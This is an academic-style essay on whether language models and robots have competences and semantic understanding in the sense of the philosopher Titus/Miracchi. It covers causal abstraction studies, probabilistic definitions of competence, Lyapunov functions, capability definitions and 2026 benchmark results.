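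In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), Titus proposes the Functioning Criterion, under which a system understands meaning only if the meanings of its internal states can causally explain how it works and what it does. Titus leaves open whether more is required. For the sake of argument, Titus also allows that only formal properties ultimately drive the system, as long as meaning features in the best explanation. Titus concedes more to computationalists here than in the 2020 paper.

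Titus argued that ChatGPT and other language models of the time probably failed the criterion. Titus's Statistical Hypothesis is that their output looked meaningful because patterns in where words occur correlate closely with what people use the words to mean. Titus thought the most promising way to show otherwise was causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a simpler causal model correctly describes what happens inside a network.

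For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that it starts by adding the first two and storing the result. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 4, 5 and 6. Then they repeat the first run, but replace the internal state that seems to hold the sum of the first two numbers with the corresponding state from the second run. If they are right, the network should answer 12, because it adds 9 and 3.

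In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues used this method on the language model BERT and found a causal model that partly explained how it judged inferences between sentences. Titus objected that the researchers had not ruled out a rival model based on word statistics, and that they had studied a version of BERT with extra training on labeled examples of the relevant structure. The result therefore did not show that learning to predict text is enough to produce sensitivity to meaning.

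Researchers have since applied interventions to other models and to less clear-cut features of language. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favors one sentence structure over another, such as "gave the child a book" over "gave a book to the child". When they edited the part of a model's internal vectors that encoded this preference, the model's choice of structure shifted to match. The vectors also encoded error signals that might have explained how the model adapts to examples in its prompt, but the model did not use them when producing sentences. Titus's method requires this distinction between information that is merely present in the basis and information that makes a difference. But verb bias is largely a fact about word patterns, so the result is compatible with the Statistical Hypothesis.

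*Invariant Atoms* (2026) comes closer to testing meaning. The researchers compared sentences with versions whose meaning had been altered, and split the resulting change in the model's internal state into a few directions. They then edited those directions and scored how far the model's predictions moved toward a target, with 0 meaning no progress and 1 meaning they reached it. In one model, DeepSeek-MoE, removing the relevant directions gave a median score of 0.290, compared with 0.002 for inactive directions and −0.013 for shuffled ones. They found a consistent separation in all seven model families they tested.

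These results are good evidence that language models have internal states that vary with meaning and affect what the models predict. They don't refute the Statistical Hypothesis, because sentences with different meanings also tend to be followed by different words. But its supporters now need to specify which word statistics explain the results, since otherwise almost any result would fit the hypothesis. The two explanations may also be compatible, because a network could learn to predict words by keeping track of what a text is about. Titus considered this possibility and found no strong evidence for it in the research of the time.

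Causal abstraction has its own weaknesses. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes a standard score for it, based on how often the altered network and the simpler model give the same output. The score doesn't measure whether they reach that output in the same way. Success also means less if researchers use a very complicated rule to match the network's states to the model's variables, because the rule itself may then account for much of the agreement.

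The simpler model is also usually an algorithm, as in the addition example. Showing that a network implements it relates one computational description to another, whereas Titus's agent model is supposed to describe what a whole agent does in its surroundings. To test an agent model, researchers would have to vary the surroundings as well as the internal states. They could give the network the same dinner invitation twice, once from a colleague and once from a friend who wants advice on the wording, and find out which internal states make it treat the first as an invitation and the second as a draft.

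## What a competence is and how it could be measured

In the competence framework, the agent model describes an agent's competences. An agent has a competence if it is likely enough to succeed when it tries to do something, over a sufficiently large range of conditions. If *C* is the range of conditions and *t* is the required reliability, this means:

Pr(the agent succeeds | the agent tries, in conditions *C*) ≥ *t*

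In the notes to the 2019 article, Titus explains that these are objective conditional probabilities, not frequencies. A fair coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads if someone flips it, even if nobody ever does. Likewise, an agent can have a competence it has never used. Trials are evidence of a competence, and she adds that we may sometimes be able to see directly that someone is acting competently.

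### Achievements and failures

An achievement is a success that comes from competence. A beginner who hits the bull's-eye by luck has succeeded but has not exercised a competence. If a gust of wind blows a skilled archer's arrow off course, the archer has exercised a competence and failed. Titus calls such a failure a degenerate exercise.

In *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem*, Miracchi (2015) treats successes as more fundamental than degenerate exercises, which are failures that still count as exercises of a competence. Every competence must be able to produce successes, but a perfectly reliable one would have no degenerate exercises. A failure counts as an exercise of competence only because the agent does something that would succeed in suitable conditions.

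Good intentions are not enough for competence. Titus describes a "merely well-meaning" person who wants to know the truth but reasons badly, for example by preferring complicated explanations to simple ones. This person tries but systematically fails, and may not be able to tell that they are failing. These failures are not degenerate exercises of a competence, because the person has no competence to exercise.

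In the 2019 notes, Titus accepts that her earlier description of degenerate exercises, which relied on their having the same internal processing as a success, may pick out the right cases but may not explain what makes them degenerate. She does not want philosophers to settle that question by reflection alone.

### Purpose, point of view and consciousness

The word "tries" links a competence to an agent's purposes. A heart reliably pumps blood but does not aim to. In the 2015 paper, Miracchi holds that the aims involved in competence are mental and are part of the agent's point of view. A competent reasoner is drawn to a line of reasoning because it leads to knowledge, even if they could not put this into words.

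Competence involves a point of view, but it also depends on the agent's relation to the world. Philosophers sometimes imagine a brain in a vat whose experiences seem normal but are all false. On Titus's view, this brain would have no competence to know anything about the world, because it would be completely unreliable. Titus even doubts that it could have the same point of view as a normal person.

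The role of consciousness is less settled. In the 2020 paper, Titus uses the example of a difficult yoga pose, balancing on the forearms. People doing it are keenly aware of how their weight is distributed, and Titus says there is no evidence that anyone can do it unconsciously. Titus therefore warns researchers not to assume that they can fully describe such behavior without mentioning consciousness. This is a reason to include consciousness in the description at first, but it does not show that a robot would need to be conscious to keep its balance.

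Unlike Titus, Coelho Mollo characterizes intelligence in purely behavioral terms in *Intelligent Behaviour*. Researchers can apply such an account to animals and machines without first finding out whether they have a point of view. Titus's account is harder to apply, but it is meant to pick out minded agents in particular.

### A robot that opens doors

An invented example shows how much depends on the range of conditions. Suppose a robot tries to open 100 doors in each of three settings:

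| Setting | Doors opened |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, with good light and familiar handles | 90 |
| Dim light and familiar handles | 85 |
| Good light and unfamiliar handles | 20 |

Suppose also that competence requires an 80% success rate. The same robot is competent if the range includes only familiar handles, where it opens 175 of 200 doors (87.5%), but not if the range includes all three settings, where it opens 195 of 300 (65%).

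The average of 65% does not show why the first robot failed. A second robot that opened 65 doors in every setting would have the same average but be worse with familiar handles and much better with unfamiliar ones. Engineers would need to improve the two robots in different ways.

Whether a robot passes also depends on the mix of conditions. In a building where 90% of the doors have familiar handles, half of them in dim light, the first robot would open about 81% of the doors and pass. If only 80% had familiar handles, it would open 74% and fail.

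The range also affects how we classify a failure. The robot might mistake a new door handle for a familiar one and fail to open the door. If the competence is opening doors with familiar handles, the robot may have exercised it degenerately. If the competence is opening doors of every kind, the robot does not have it, so the failure cannot be a degenerate exercise of it.

Some machine learning researchers define capabilities much as Titus defines competences, but without requiring the model to have aims. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failed item does not show that the model lacks a capability, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a threshold to separate tasks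 that a model can reliably solve from those it occasionally solves by a lucky guess.

### Robustness, flexibility and autonomy

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. Strength is how likely the behavior is in the relevant conditions, and robustness is how wide a range those conditions cover. A dog that always sits when its owner tells it to, but ignores everyone else, has a strong disposition that is not very robust. The door robot is fairly robust to changes in light but not to changes in handles.

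Flexibility concerns how an agent succeeds. A robot that pulls every handle the same way could be robust if its gripper happened to fit most handles. A more flexible robot would change its grip, or push the door with its elbow if it was carrying something. Kasirzadeh and McGeer draw a related distinction between habits and skills, which they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone acting from habit repeats an earlier performance, whereas a skilled person adapts to the situation and continues to learn.

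Miracchi quotes the definition of autonomy in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In their definition, an autonomous agent learns what it can to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge. With enough experience, its behavior can become effectively independent of what it knew at the start.

A robot vacuum cleaner that learned the layout of a house would be autonomous to some degree by this definition, even if it had no aims of its own. The competence framework requires more, because an agent exercises a competence only when it pursues such an aim. An animal might also have an aim without being able to learn a better way to pursue it. For example, it might want to catch flies but be born with a fixed way of catching them.

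### Measuring progress toward a goal

Titus suggests that researchers could describe some competences with a Lyapunov function, a tool from the mathematics of changing systems. The function assigns a number *L*(*x*) to each state *x* in a region around the goal state *x*<sub>0</sub>, with three properties:

- *L*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) = 0, so the number is zero at the goal.
- *L*(*x*) > 0 in every other state in the region.
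- *dL/dt* ≤ 0, so the number never rises as the system moves.

The steam engine from the robotics paper provides a simple case. Let *e* again be the difference between the engine's speed and the set speed, and let *L* = *e*<sup>2</sup>. The earlier equation then gives:

*dL/dt* = −2 · (*b* + *k*<sub>p</sub>) / (*m* + *k*<sub>d</sub>) · *e*<sup>2</sup>

With positive settings, this is negative whenever the engine is running too fast or too slowly, so the engine always gets closer to the set speed. An engineer can prove this without calculating every path the speed might take.

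The third property alone does not guarantee success, because *L* could stay the same without ever rising. A robot that stopped halfway to a door would still satisfy it. To prove that the robot reaches the door, an engineer needs a stronger condition, such as that *L* keeps falling until the robot reaches the goal.

Such a function appeals to Titus because it gives structure to the difference between achievements and failures without defining that difference by the agent's internal processing. The region where the function works could represent part of the competence's range of conditions. If something pushed the agent out of that region, its failure might count as a degenerate exercise of the competence.

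Titus acknowledges that the space of possible states has to be smooth enough for calculus, which is hard to ensure for anything other than space and time. For example, the angle of a door changes smoothly, but no obvious quantity measures how far someone is from understanding a letter. Researchers might have to idealize the space or weaken their assumptions about how the system moves between states. Titus thinks it would also be informative if no such model worked.

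The notes don't discuss two further problems. First, an ordinary Lyapunov function can guarantee an outcome, but a competent agent only has to be likely to succeed, so researchers would often need a probabilistic version. Second, a Lyapunov function can describe how reliably a system reaches a state, but researchers need other evidence that the state is the system's goal. For example, a marble rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl has a Lyapunov function (its energy) but no goal.

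### Thresholds, conditions and failing animals

One objection to the definition is that its thresholds are vague. Miracchi accepts that what counts as sufficiently large often varies with the competence, and that it may depend on context or have no exact answer. This seems reasonable, since a very good baseball hitter gets a hit in only about 30% of at bats, but a surgeon with that success rate at a routine operation would be incompetent. Researchers can also report success rates for each condition and leave the threshold to whoever needs to decide whether a system is competent.

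The choice of conditions is a more serious problem, because a researcher could make almost any system look competent by leaving out the conditions in which it fails. Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem. On some theories, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, but every process belongs to many types, which differ in reliability. "Seeing" is less reliable than "seeing a large object in good light." If a type is described so narrowly that it fits only one occasion, its reliability is either 100% or 0%.

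Titus answers the generality problem for beliefs with the C-Typing Thesis. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* defends this thesis partly because it gives the inquirer's own agency a role in justification. A similar answer might work for people and animals, whose aims we often know. If someone is trying to get out of a burning building, unfamiliar handles and smoke are clearly relevant conditions. This answer is less helpful for a robot, because we would first have to know what, if anything, the robot is trying to do. Until then, the conditions reflect what its users want from it.

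Critics also point out that animals often fail to achieve their aims. Titus replies that these critics may be mistaken about the animals' aims. A bird may sing reliably without knowing that singing attracts mates. In that case, singing is the bird's own aim, and attracting a mate is only the behavior's evolutionary function.

This is convincing for birdsong but less so for hunting. A predator that catches its prey in a minority of attempts still seems to be trying to catch it. Titus could apply the point about thresholds and say that hunting is so difficult that a low success rate is enough. This would be better than saying that the predator is competent at stalking or chasing, because if we can always choose a smaller aim after a failure, no failure will count against competence.

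### Whether a machine is trying

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also define abilities in terms of trying, but their sense of trying does not require a mind. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries." It tries if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

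This condition excludes coincidences. Suppose a user tells a language model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". Researchers would discard outputs that fail the test and calculate the success rate from the rest. They should be cautious if few outputs remain.

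Harding and Sharadin cite a realistic case of the same problem. In a 2019 study, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT did well on standard tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples the researchers had designed to defeat them.

The two accounts differ on the range of conditions in which a system must succeed. Harding and Sharadin require a model to succeed in only one set of background conditions. They would probably treat light as a background condition and the doors as test items, so a robot that opened every kind of door in good light could have the ability even if it always failed in the dark. On Titus's account, those failures might count against it. Harding and Sharadin's definition is useful for safety testing, where researchers want to know whether any prompt would lead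 a model to do something dangerous. Titus's is more useful to someone who has to rely on the robot.

They also disagree about where competence is located. Harding and Sharadin follow Chomsky in locating it inside the system, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* argues that researchers should allow for superficial constraints that prevent a person or machine from showing what it knows. In this sense, a robot with a weak hand might know how to open a heavy door, but it would not be competent to do so in Titus's sense, because the hand is part of the agent.

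A thermostat would pass a test like Harding and Sharadin's, since it responds to changes in temperature and ignores irrelevant changes, so passing does not show that a machine has an aim in Titus's sense. Harding and Sharadin accept that no behavioral test can separate two abilities that always produce the same behavior. They recommend also looking inside the model, but the results are hard to interpret, as the discussion of the Functioning Criterion showed.

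Engineers can measure how often a machine succeeds when given a task, but the framework's definition of competence concerns how often it succeeds when it tries. These rates can differ even on a thin notion of trying, because a language model may refuse a request it could have carried out. Without a way to identify a machine's aims, researchers can measure its reliability but can't establish that it has a competence.

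### Brittleness and the systems of 2026

Reliability is still enough to test Titus's claim that substituting form for meaning made AI systems "brittle, inflexible, and highly specialized." In the 2020 paper, Titus argued that formal systems could reproduce what intelligent agents do, but only in specialized and restricted circumstances. The evidence included robots' difficulties at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition, and neural networks' trouble transferring what they learned to new problems.

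The best systems of 2026 are not highly specialized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, along with leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity and the use of computers and browsers. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player must work out the goal without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It adapted this efficiently partly by writing a formal representation of each game's rules in a compact symbolic form.

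R&D World points out that games of this kind are still bounded and deterministic. It also describes a test in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do research on their own. The agents could review literature, write code and run experiments, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' feedback.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work because it consists of real freelance projects. Evaluators judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

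The natural standard of comparison for the 41.3% score is nearer 50% than 100%, because if evaluators compared two equally good professionals in this way, each would match or beat the other at least half the time. The score is therefore not the chance that Fable does acceptable work. It is also an average over different kinds of projects, like the door robot's 65%, so it doesn't show whether Fable succeeds on nearly all projects of some kinds and fails on the rest, or is moderately unreliable on all kinds. The first pattern would fit Titus's description better.

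Robots remain less reliable. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, after some practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. In a separate study, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. This supports Titus's view that researchers should attribute an ability to the whole system, because the same model can succeed or fail depending on how it is connected to the robot.

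These results count against the 2020 claim. General-purpose models now do many kinds of work that nobody has broken down into formal rules for them, and their remaining failures do not show that form is the cause. Titus could reply that a model connected to users, tools and the internet is no longer an isolated formal system, and that this larger system may respond to meaning. But in 2020 Titus thought the only practical way to build such a system was to start with simple robots and gradually make their activities more intelligent. Developers instead made most of this progress by training models on text and other data.

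High scores do not refute Titus's separate claim about minds. A client chooses the goal of a freelance project, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 choose the goal of each game. A model that works out the goal and reaches it has shown that it can pursue a goal reliably, but it might do this without caring about the result or having a point of view. Someone who thinks that having an aim just means pursuing a goal reliably and adaptably will say that the model already has aims. On Titus's account, researchers would also need evidence that the goal matters to the model itself.
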